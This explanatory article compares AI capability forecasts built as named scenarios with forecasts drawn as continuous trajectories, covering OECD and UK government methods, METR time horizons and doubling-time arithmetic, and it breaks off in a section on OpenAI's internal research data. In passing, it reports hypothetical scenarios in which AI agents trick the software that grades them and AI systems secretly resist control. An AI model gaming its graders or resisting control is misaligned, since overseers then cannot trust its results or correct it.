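# Presenting AI capability forecasts as scenarios or as trajectories

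## What is the difference between a scenario and a trajectory?

Most forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems may be able to do take one of two forms. Some forecasters describe a handful of possible futures, usually called scenarios, and give each a name. Others draw a curve of some measured ability over the years, usually called a trajectory, with a band around it to show how uncertain they are. Writers on AI do not always use the two terms this way.

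The same expectation can be presented as a scenario or as a trajectory. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a scenario called "Progress Continues". In it, AI systems in 2030 can do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month. The systems often work on their own within goals and limits that people set, and they deal with other people as the task requires. They still have trouble learning as they go and handling complicated physical situations.

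A forecaster needs something to measure in order to draw this as a curve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the testing nonprofit METR updates from time to time, gives the length of software task that each leading system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report by the UK Government Office for Science, puts METR's figure for February 2026 at about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, a little under four doublings from there. Someone who expects month-long tasks by the middle of 2030 could therefore draw a line that doubles about every 14 months. It would reach 24 hours in spring 2027, 48 in mid-2028, 96 in summer 2029 and 167 in mid-2030. The band around the line might run from 56 to 500 hours in 2030, a factor of three either way, and be narrower in earlier years.

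Both versions put month-long tasks in 2030, but the line could prove wrong as early as 2027. It also shows the implied speed, a doubling every 14 months, which is half the pace that METR found for the years since 2019. (Hobbs and colleagues worked from evidence up to October 2025, before the 12-hour measurement.) But the line leaves out supervision, learning and the physical world. It also requires two assumptions that are not in the description: that METR's software tasks can stand in for professional work in general, and that "can do" means succeeding half the time.

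### Definitions

A forecast in the strict sense states what its author thinks will happen, or how likely it is. People also use the word loosely for any account of the future that should help others prepare, and a scenario is a forecast only in that loose sense. It describes a possible future that its author considers plausible but does not predict. GO-Science calls scenarios "structured, evidence informed narratives that explore a range of plausible futures". A set of scenarios can be non-exhaustive, meaning that it leaves out some possible futures, so it is possible that none of the scenarios will come true. GO-Science does not claim that its own five scenarios are exhaustive, and it expects the real future to mix elements of them.

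Forecasters often distinguish their scenarios by endpoint, which is the state of AI capability at a fixed date. Endpoints can be numerical. For example, Hobbs and colleagues score each of their futures on nine abilities, from language to robotic intelligence, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine, and in the scenario "Progress Stalls" the best systems are still at those levels in 2030.

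A trajectory is the value of a capability measure at every date over a period. If the measure stands at H₀ at time t₀ and doubles every D months, the trajectory is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D)

and the endpoint for 2030 is the value of H on one date. Getting from the curve to the endpoint is a matter of reading off a number. The reverse needs more information, because any number of curves pass through the same point. AI systems could reach month-long tasks in 2027 and then stand still, or improve very little until 2029 and then leap, and a ministry of labour would want to know which.

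A probability distribution divides a total probability of 1 among the possible outcomes. For example, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on the question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* (The index is a general measure of AI capability, explained below.) In April 2026, their prices implied a 28% chance of a top score between 170 and 175, 26% for 175 to 180, 18% for 165 to 170, and smaller chances for the ranges further out. The mode is the most probable outcome, here 170 to 175. The median is the value with half the probability on each side, here about 174. An interval is a range that contains a stated share of the probability, such as 165 to 184, which contained about 80% here.

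The mode and the median differ in a lopsided distribution, and this has caused confusion about AI forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a dated scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians were somewhat later. The median arrival date tends to be later than the mode because a technology can arrive decades later than expected but not before today.

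The band around a trajectory consists of one such interval for each date. It doesn't show how outcomes at different dates are related. For example, readers can't tell from the band alone how likely AI capabilities are to be near the top in 2030 if they are near the bottom in 2027.

### Three choices in one

A forecaster choosing between scenarios and trajectories makes three decisions: whether to present a few cases or a continuum of possible values, whether to specify only the end state or the whole path to it, and whether to attach probabilities. Existing forecasts show that named cases can describe a whole path or carry probabilities, and that probabilities don't have to come on a curve, though people often treat these decisions as one.

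| Forecast | Futures it covers | What it fixes | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues, four OECD scenarios | Four named cases | The state of AI in 2030 | None |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI 2027 | One story with two endings | The path, in dated episodes | None for the story as a whole, though its authors gave a most likely year |
| METR's trend line, extended forward | A continuum, if it has a band | The path, at every date | Only what the forecaster builds into the band |
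| Manifold's question | Eight ranges of score | The highest score reported at the end of 2026 | One for each range |

AI 2027 is both a scenario and a path. It proceeds period by period from mid-2025, and each period was written before work began on the next. The Manifold question gives probabilities without describing a path. A survey can also give probabilities without a path, by asking experts how likely they think each named scenario is.

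METR publishes a series of measurements with a trend line through them, which becomes a forecast when someone extends the line. The extended line alone describes a single future, so it is one case among many, just as the story in AI 2027 is. It represents a continuum of futures only if it has an uncertainty band, and the width of that band depends on which uncertainties it includes. A band that covers only errors in measuring today's systems is much narrower than one that also allows for the trend speeding up or slowing down.

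A publication can also use more than one combination. The OECD, for example, gives a short account of how the world reaches each of its four scenarios and plots all four as curves of task length in an annex.

A forecast that uses the word "trajectory" may not describe a path over time. The OECD paper has "trajectories" in its title, but it centres on four scenarios that differ in where AI stands in 2030. GO-Science sorts its five scenarios into three "technological trajectories", according to whether progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. Two scenarios share the slow trajectory and two the middle one, and they differ in such things as adoption, security and jobs. A trajectory in the British report is therefore a group of scenarios defined by an endpoint. In the slow trajectory, for example, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. Under the heading "2030 trajectory",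 the report explains that it concentrates on outcomes by 2030 and does not try to follow advances model by model. Readers should check that a document gives values for the years in between before they take a rate of progress from it, even if it uses the word "trajectory".

### What the capability measures mean

The simplest measure is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test problems that a system gets right. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a November 2026 post in the newsletter thezvi, reported scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The model scored 79% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 97.7% with a harness from its provider. A benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on the set-up as well as the model.

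A single benchmark can also measure progress only over a limited range. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that very different levels of ability produce almost the same score near 0% and near 100%, so a benchmark's curve flattens at the top whether or not progress has slowed. Epoch built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to avoid this problem. The index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, using statistical estimates of how hard each benchmark is, based on the results of models tested on several of them. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. In November 2026, thezvi gave a score of 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was the highest at the time and within the range that the Manifold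 traders had thought most likely in April.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Individual scores are not precise to the decimal place. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model, ran from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at that rate.

A time horizon has the advantage of a familiar unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced it, defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which an AI system has a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate instead, and is shorter because AI systems succeed less often at longer tasks. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours can still reliably succeed at some two-hour tasks and reliably fail at others. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon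 of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. An AI system that completes the task usually needs a fraction of that time. The human is a skilled professional who is new to the project, so someone who already knew it would finish sooner. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with precise instructions and a result that a program can check.

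Time horizons are quite different outside those fields, so a phrase like "month-long tasks" is incomplete unless it specifies which tasks. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. In their "Progress Stalls" scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assume that 50% horizons level off at twice their 2025 values, which puts software engineering at four hours and operating a computer to reach a specific goal at three minutes.

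The 12-hour figure from February 2026 was already close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. METR returned to the problem on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new plot includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

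The doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. With two measurements, it is the number of months between them divided by the number of doublings. From METR's series, GO-Science quotes time horizons of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026. That is a factor of 180, or seven and a half doublings in 23 months, which gives a doubling time of about three months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives four months. Four months is a reasonable current value. It also fits the ECI. When Epoch launched the index, it estimated that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon,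 so a rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months.

The forecast for 2030 depends heavily on the choice of doubling time. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 2,000 hours (one working year) by June 2030, while a four-month doubling time gives nearly 100,000 hours (49 working years).

Even the recent slope may be unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten and take up the same space on METR's chart. Above 30 minutes, each doubling again added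 nearly the same difficulty, so the horizon is still of some use as a measure for longer tasks. But a doubling time that includes the months when systems crossed the 2-to-30-minute range, such as the one from GO-Science's two figures, may well be too short for the years ahead.

Progress on tests may also differ from progress on real work. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR-based projections with data from inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that the company's systems could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly than either an extension of METR's chart or AI 2027 would imply. Four months at one company is weak evidence for a trend, and METR itself warns that its tasks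 are cleaner than most paid work. Both curves could be correct, one for tests and one for work. In that case, a forecaster has to decide which of the two a trajectory describes before drawing it.

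## How are sets of named scenarios built?

Scenario planning began in military strategy. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, at the RAND Corporation, wrote scenarios to think through how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. Pierre Wack later developed the practice at the oil company Shell, where his team got managers to consider a steep rise in the oil price before the 1973 oil shock.

People who build AI scenarios often start from several uncertainties, which soon produce more combinations than a reader could take in. Much of their work is therefore choosing which futures to leave out. Anyone who uses a set of scenarios needs to know what its builders excluded and why.

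### The British method

The UK government has two sets of scenarios, and the method comes from the earlier one, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The team consulted more than 70 experts and worked quickly because the results had to inform the AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

The team began with 27 factors that mattered to the future of AI and were hard to predict, such as how far developers could interpret the inner workings of their models, or how much conflict there would be in the world. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. They put factors that seemed important but fairly certain into the background of every scenario. For example, they expected a few companies to stay at or near the frontier of AI, so none of the scenarios explores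 what would happen otherwise.

For each critical uncertainty, the team then wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI systems improve gradually, work by "call and response" under human oversight and cannot improve themselves. At the high end, an early form of artificial general intelligence acts without human input, including in the physical world, and can set its own goals. The Government Office for Science called this approach an "unrealistically binary simplification", but needed it to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

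To narrow down the 32 combinations, the team used morphological analysis, a method for problems with many unquantifiable factors. An analyst takes outcomes two at a time and asks whether both could hold in the same world. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 questions. Each is far easier than judging a complete future, and each "no" eliminates the eight combinations that contain that pair of outcomes. The team discarded the combinations it found particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for a final five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The team wrote full narratives only after the vote, and put back the detail that the two-outcome axes had removed.

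The team left any new action by the UK government out of the scenarios so that officials could test their own policies against each one. It also avoided largely benign futures, because most of the experts thought managing the risks would require policy.

### A small consistency test

The elimination step is easier to follow with three uncertainties than with five. If capability, adoption (how widely people and firms use AI) and labour displacement (how many workers AI replaces) can each be low or high, there are eight combinations. GO-Science's 2026 report lists how each uncertainty affects the others, and two of these relationships can serve as rules for eliminating combinations. Large-scale displacement requires high adoption, and less capable systems are likely to displace fewer workers. Applied strictly, these rules exclude high displacement wherever adoption or capability is low.

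| | Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Stays |
| 2 | Low | Low | High | Out, breaks both rules |
| 3 | Low | High | Low | Stays |
| 4 | Low | High | High | Out, capability too low |
| 5 | High | Low | Low | Stays |
| 6 | High | Low | High | Out, adoption too low |
| 7 | High | High | Low | Stays |
| 8 | High | High | High | Stays |

Each rule removes two combinations, but they overlap on one, so three go and five stay.

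Neither rule is logically necessary. GO-Science adds that even uneven adoption could displace many workers, and a panel that gave weight to this would restore combination 6. Whether the panel keeps a combination depends on how unlikely it must be to count as implausible.

A combination can also pass the test and still not appear in the set. In combination 5, AI is very capable but organisations hardly use it. GO-Science accepts that this could happen, for instance if access is tightly restricted or if laws and workplace culture hinder adoption. But in its scenarios, adoption generally rises with capability, and none of the five describes this combination.

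### The 2026 revision

For the revised set, GO-Science made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, bringing the total to six, and replaced the two outcomes for each uncertainty with a scale from 1 to 5. The ends of the scale are the plausible extremes for 2030, so a 1 for adoption still means widespread use and a 5 for security still leaves some malicious use.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Global cooperation |
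|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3* | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

*\*The annex on changes since the first set gives 2.*

Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 15,625 combinations. GO-Science describes a shortlist and a vote only for the original set of scenarios, and four of the new scenarios are reworked versions of old ones. One of the changes illustrates the adoption rule from the small test. When GO-Science reworked "AI Disrupts the Workforce" into Transformation Economy, it raised the adoption score from 3 to 5 because so many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread. Open Frontier has the lowest capability score but a 3 for displacement. A panel might have rejected this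 combination if the only scores available were "low" and "high".

Scenarios with the same capability score have almost identical descriptions of what AI can do. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, for example, AI systems beat experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software engineering, and complete tasks in those fields that would take a skilled person days. They remain weak at open-ended work and at retaining skills learnt after deployment. After 2028, progress slows in Slow Burn because computing power and specialised data are in short supply and current designs reach their limits, and in Open Frontier because geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips.

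AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so a reader can compare the two scenarios to see how the other uncertainties change the outcome when capability is held fixed. Unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth, where people still take part in most tasks and many new jobs appear, but climbs to levels seen in recessions in Transformation Economy.

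Take-Off is the only scenario that scores 5 for capability, and it has the lowest possible score for security, so the set contains no future in which AI systems surpass experts at nearly everything and are also safe. The original set included a scenario closer to that future, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", which scored 4 for safety. GO-Science merged it with a scenario that scored 1, because the two overlapped, and the result became Take-Off. As a result, readers can't separate the effects of very high capability from the effects of AI systems that secretly resist control.

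### The OECD's method

Hobbs and colleagues sorted futures by how fast the best AI systems improve up to 2030, rather than by combining several uncertainties. Their four scenarios are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The scenarios include investment, public opinion and policy as possible causes of a faster or slower pace, but do not describe how AI affects jobs or security. They describe the AI systems themselves in much more detail than the British scenarios do.

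The detail comes from the OECD's nine capability indicators, on which 5 is roughly human level.

| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking (checking one's own reasoning) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
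| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence (acting independently in natural surroundings) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The 2030 scores are hypothetical, and because they are whole numbers, they miss smaller differences. In Progress Slows, five of the nine abilities improve by less than a full level and so keep their old score, although Hobbs and colleagues describe the systems as markedly more capable than those of 2025. Language and social interaction each have the same score in Slows and Continues, so readers need the written descriptions to tell the two scenarios apart on these abilities. In Continues, for example, AI systems can maintain relationships with several people over time, while in Slows they manage only simple dealings with more than one person.

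Each scenario also has a route to 2030, a historical precedent, and arguments for and against its plausibility. The precedent for Stalls is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The other precedents are the discovery of antibiotics (Slows), Moore's law (Continues), and the falling cost of DNA sequencing (Accelerates). These precedents show that technologies have followed all four courses, but they don't help predict which one AI will follow.

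In all four scenarios, the nine abilities keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to one another. Hobbs and colleagues added eight variants, two for each scenario, that relax this assumption.

| Variant | Based on | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A. AI as a Narrow Tool | Stalls | Problem solving rises to 3 |
| B. Simple AI Agents | Stalls | Metacognition rises to 3 |
| C. Simple Robots | Slows | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence rise to 3 |
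| D. Socially-Limited AI | Slows | Social interaction falls to 2 |
| E. Forgetful AI | Continues | Knowledge, learning and memory falls to 3, problem solving to 3, social interaction to 2 |
| F. Digital-Only AI | Continues | Vision falls to 3, both physical abilities to 2 |
| G. Artificial General Intelligence | Accelerates | Both physical abilities rise to 5 |
| H. Superintelligence | Accelerates | Both physical abilities rise to 5, and all others go beyond it |

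Forgetful AI involves the same kind of reasoning as the British consistency test. An AI system that can't retain what it learns will also be worse at dealing with people it has met before and at problems that depend on context. Variant H extends the fastest scenario further and has little to do with uneven progress.

The evidence behind the set includes published research, extrapolated trends and interviews with nine experts, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. The interviewers asked, for instance, what peak performance the experts expected by 2030 and what the best systems would still be unable to do reliably. The experts expected levels that matched the Slows and Continues scenarios. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, including, for some, a plateau or superintelligence. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the draft.

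Hobbs and colleagues chose a small panel of nine people for their knowledge of computer science and robotics. That expertise is better suited to questions about memory or reasoning than to questions about the supply of electricity and investment, which the team treats as important to the pace of progress.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by Bengio, soon brought the OECD's scenarios to a wider audience by adopting them for its own outlook to 2030. This adoption is not independent confirmation, because the report's writing team gave input to Hobbs and colleagues, and Bengio was one of their nine interviewees.

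### Two variables on the surface

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (July 2025) uses two variables to set out five scenarios. One is whether AI-automated research rapidly increases capability or progress levels off into narrower applications. The other is whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete.

Two variables with two values each would produce only four of the five scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations says it started with 25 factors that could change important decisions and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no statement, usually with a threshold. For example, "Automated AI R&D" is true if AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold. "Powerful open-weight models" is true if the public has access to the weights (the learned numbers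 that make up a model) of at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations.

Nine such statements give 512 combinations. The team went through pairs and triplets of statements, as in the British method, and each pair it ruled out eliminated 128 of the 512. For example, it excluded an escalating AI race between the United States and China in worlds without automated AI research, reasoning that neither government would then see AI as urgent enough. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten archetypes and judged which were most relevant to decision-makers.

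The choice of factors matters as much as the elimination. The Centre for Future Generations dropped job losses from its core list because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become, whereas GO-Science gave labour displacement its own scale. A separate scale is useful if job losses don't simply follow from capability. For example, the scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability but very different labour markets, and a set built on the Centre's nine factors can't directly represent that difference.

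The think tank's scenarios are also dated stories, each with two endings, so readers can't tell from a scenario's name how capable AI is at the end. In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. In 2027 the leading company bets on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model so far. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, investors lose interest and society gets used to modest, helpful AI. In the other, capability jumps, and within a year criminals are using freely available agents to hack on a large scale.

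### Gaps and overlaps

Hobbs and colleagues state that their scenarios and variants are not collectively exhaustive. For example, progress could be fast until 2027 and then stop, and there may be influences that nobody has thought of. The names of the four scenarios can obscure this, because progress has to stall, slow, continue or accelerate unless it goes into reverse. But the scenario descriptions are much narrower than the names, so AI systems with a 5 for language and a 2 for social interaction would match none of the four scenarios or eight variants.

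The British set has gaps because the experts voted out eight combinations that had passed the consistency test, and any of those eight could still happen.

The British scenarios are also not mutually exclusive. More than one can come true, so probabilities for the five would not have to add up to 100%. GO-Science does not intend the scores as exact descriptions of 2030. If it did, no two scenarios could both be true, since capability cannot be at 1 and at 5 in the same year. Each narrative concentrates on the most pressing issues in one future, and many of those issues could arise in the others. Britain in 2030 might have both the hesitant employers of Slow Burn and the rogue AI systems of Open Frontier. One scenario can also turn into another. In its outlook to 2040 for Transformation Economy, GO-Science suggests that full automation of AI research could suddenly produce systems that vastly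 outperform experts, which would bring that world close to Take-Off.

### How little progress is plausible?

The OECD set includes a slower future than the British one. In the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, the best AI systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though companies have made them easier to use and built them into more products. The British set, from GO-Science, has no such scenario, since even its lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

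The first key finding of the 2026 report is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. They increase in all five scenarios because GO-Science included continued improvement even at the lowest point of its scale. The scenarios' agreement is therefore not evidence for the finding, which has to rest on real-world trends. GO-Science also argues that even if progress slowed sharply, better integration of existing systems could still bring gains.

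Recent experience supports setting the lowest scenario above the 2025 level of capability. In 2023, the British team's low extreme for 2030 was a system that responds when called on. By 2026, GO-Science was describing AI systems that already operated with high autonomy, so the team's slowest future was out of date four years before 2030. The OECD's lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, became outdated even faster. It describes four-hour software tasks, but METR's figure was already 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out, so on that measure the scenario can come true only if AI systems get worse.

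Neither set includes a plateau that starts now, though one is still possible. Progress Stalls puts capabilities too low, and the British minimum was well above the best systems when GO-Science set it. Someone who needs this scenario can still take most of the reasoning in Progress Stalls, such as the possibility that larger training runs stop producing worthwhile gains or that investment runs out, and apply it from a later date.

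### Diversity and likelihood

Experts cut the British shortlist from 13 scenarios to five, choosing for variety and interest, so they may have dropped the most likely one. If the vote was unrelated to likelihood, the chance of this was 8 in 13, or about 62%.

The Centre for Future Generations openly made a similar choice when it left out the case where powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. This excluded a quarter of the 512 combinations. Because powerful open models always appear alongside large-scale misuse in the finished set, a reader might mistake this editorial decision for a forecast.

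GO-Science answers this kind of objection by saying that scenarios are not predictions and that estimating their likelihood was outside the scope of the work. It holds that calculating probabilities cannot remove the uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. The scenarios are meant to challenge the assumptions behind a policy, so it is sensible to choose them for variety. Five versions of the future that everyone already expects would mostly expose the same weaknesses.

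The reply is convincing when people consider each scenario separately, but weaker when they count how many scenarios share a feature. GO-Science reports that commercial and security pressures drive rapid and extensive adoption "in most futures". It warns that such findings are not predictions, but it also regards them as signs of underlying structural features. Because the set was chosen for variety, "most" depends partly on which scenarios were chosen. Three of the five scenarios score 4 or 5 for adoption, and a different vote could have left only two with scores that high.

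Builders also judge likelihood before the vote, since ruling out a combination as implausible means judging its probability too low to consider. The Government Office for Science called a scenario plausible if the experts it consulted generally felt that it could happen, which leaves open how small a chance was enough. Builders could answer much of the objection without publishing probabilities by listing the combinations that passed the consistency test and noting, for each one they left out, whether they thought it too unlikely, too similar to another or less useful.

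## How are continuous trajectories estimated?

Forecasters produce capability curves in two main ways. Some fit a line through past measurements and extend it. Others simulate progress from what they think causes it, such as computing power and research effort. METR's time horizons are the best-known data for the first method, and one of the main simulations also relies on them.

### From test runs to a time horizon

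For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR first timed skilled professionals on tasks lasting from a second to 30 hours. The more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. Times of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours, while their ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated how long those would take.

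Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times. A run counts as either a success or a failure, and where a task gives a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. It then fits this curve to each system's results:

p = σ(β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task of length t, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals H, the logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 0.5, so H is the task length at which the system has a 50% chance of success. Logistic regression finds the H and β that best match the successes and failures.

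Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6. The curve gives it a 65% chance of completing a 30-minute task, 50% for a one-hour task, 35% for a two-hour task and 23% for a four-hour task. Its chance of success is 80% for a 12-minute task, so its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR found a similar gap in practice, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

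### From horizons to a trend

METR next plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

log₂ H = a + b × (release date)

The slope b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time D is 1/b. The 2025 paper found a D of 207 days. The first step estimates the horizons without using release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out in their re-analysis of METR's data, so the exponential growth is a finding, not an assumption of that step.

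To extend the line, a forecaster puts a recent horizon H₀ and the fitted D into the formula for steady doubling, H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D). In 2025, METR extrapolated that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Newer systems have since exceeded that trend. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, even a doubling time of 196.5 days reaches 167 hours in February 2028, before METR's range begins.

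METR uses a bootstrap to calculate the uncertainty in the slope, which shows how much the slope depends on which tasks are in the test. It redraws the data 10,000 times, randomly choosing task families, then tasks within them, then runs of those tasks, and refits the line each time. In 95% of the redraws, the doubling time was between 166 and 240 days.

The slope is more certain than any single horizon. If the sample happens to contain easy tasks, every system looks better, and the line moves up without becoming steeper. Multiplying every horizon by a factor k raises the line by log₂ k but does not change the slope b. The date at which the line reaches a given horizon then moves by D × log₂ k.

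This matters when a forecaster wants to measure task length by how long a different group of people takes. On a small set of METR's own coding problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. Measuring tasks in maintainers' time would shorten every horizon by about that factor. With a doubling time of 131 days, the line would reach a one-month horizon 10 to 18 months later in maintainers' time than in contractors' time.

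### The choice of data window

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave doubling times for three periods. The table shows how far each doubling time would take the time horizon from about 12 hours in early February 2026 to the end of 2027, 694 days later.

| Systems included | Doubling time | Doublings by end of 2027 | Horizon at end of 2027 |
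|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.5 | About 140 hours |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.3 | About 475 hours |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | 7.8 | About 2,700 hours |

In the second row, for example, 694 ÷ 130.8 is 5.31 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by 39.6. The first row gives a horizon of less than one working month, the second nearly three, and the third about 16. All three rows use the same method, so the factor of almost 20 between the first and third comes entirely from the choice of years.

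The inputs don't quite match. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March 2026. The 12-hour value includes that correction, but the three doubling times predate it.

Fitting a trend to a long window uses more data, but assumes that AI progressed at the same rate in 2019 as in 2026. A short window can pick up a change of pace, but it contains few systems, so one unusually good or bad result can change the slope. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a time horizon of 240 to 1,080 hours at the end of 2027. The other two windows give results outside this range. An interval calculated from one window therefore leaves out the uncertainty about which window to use, which may be the largest uncertainty.

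The slope also depends on the tasks. For the same period from 2023, METR's older tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, which would lead to a time horizon of only 220 hours at the end of 2027. The new tasks made the slope steeper because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new set better overall, but a forecaster who compares the two slopes could mistake the effect of the new tasks for faster AI progress.

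Some evidence also suggests that progress sped up too recently for any of the three windows to show it properly. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The unreleased models make it hard to believe that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, though according to thezvi one could still argue this from the public models alone.

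Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is missing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed. But if the estimate is right, even the fastest row in the table is an average over a period when progress was mostly slower.

### A fit by hand on real work

The same method works on any record of successes by task length, including ordinary work inside a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

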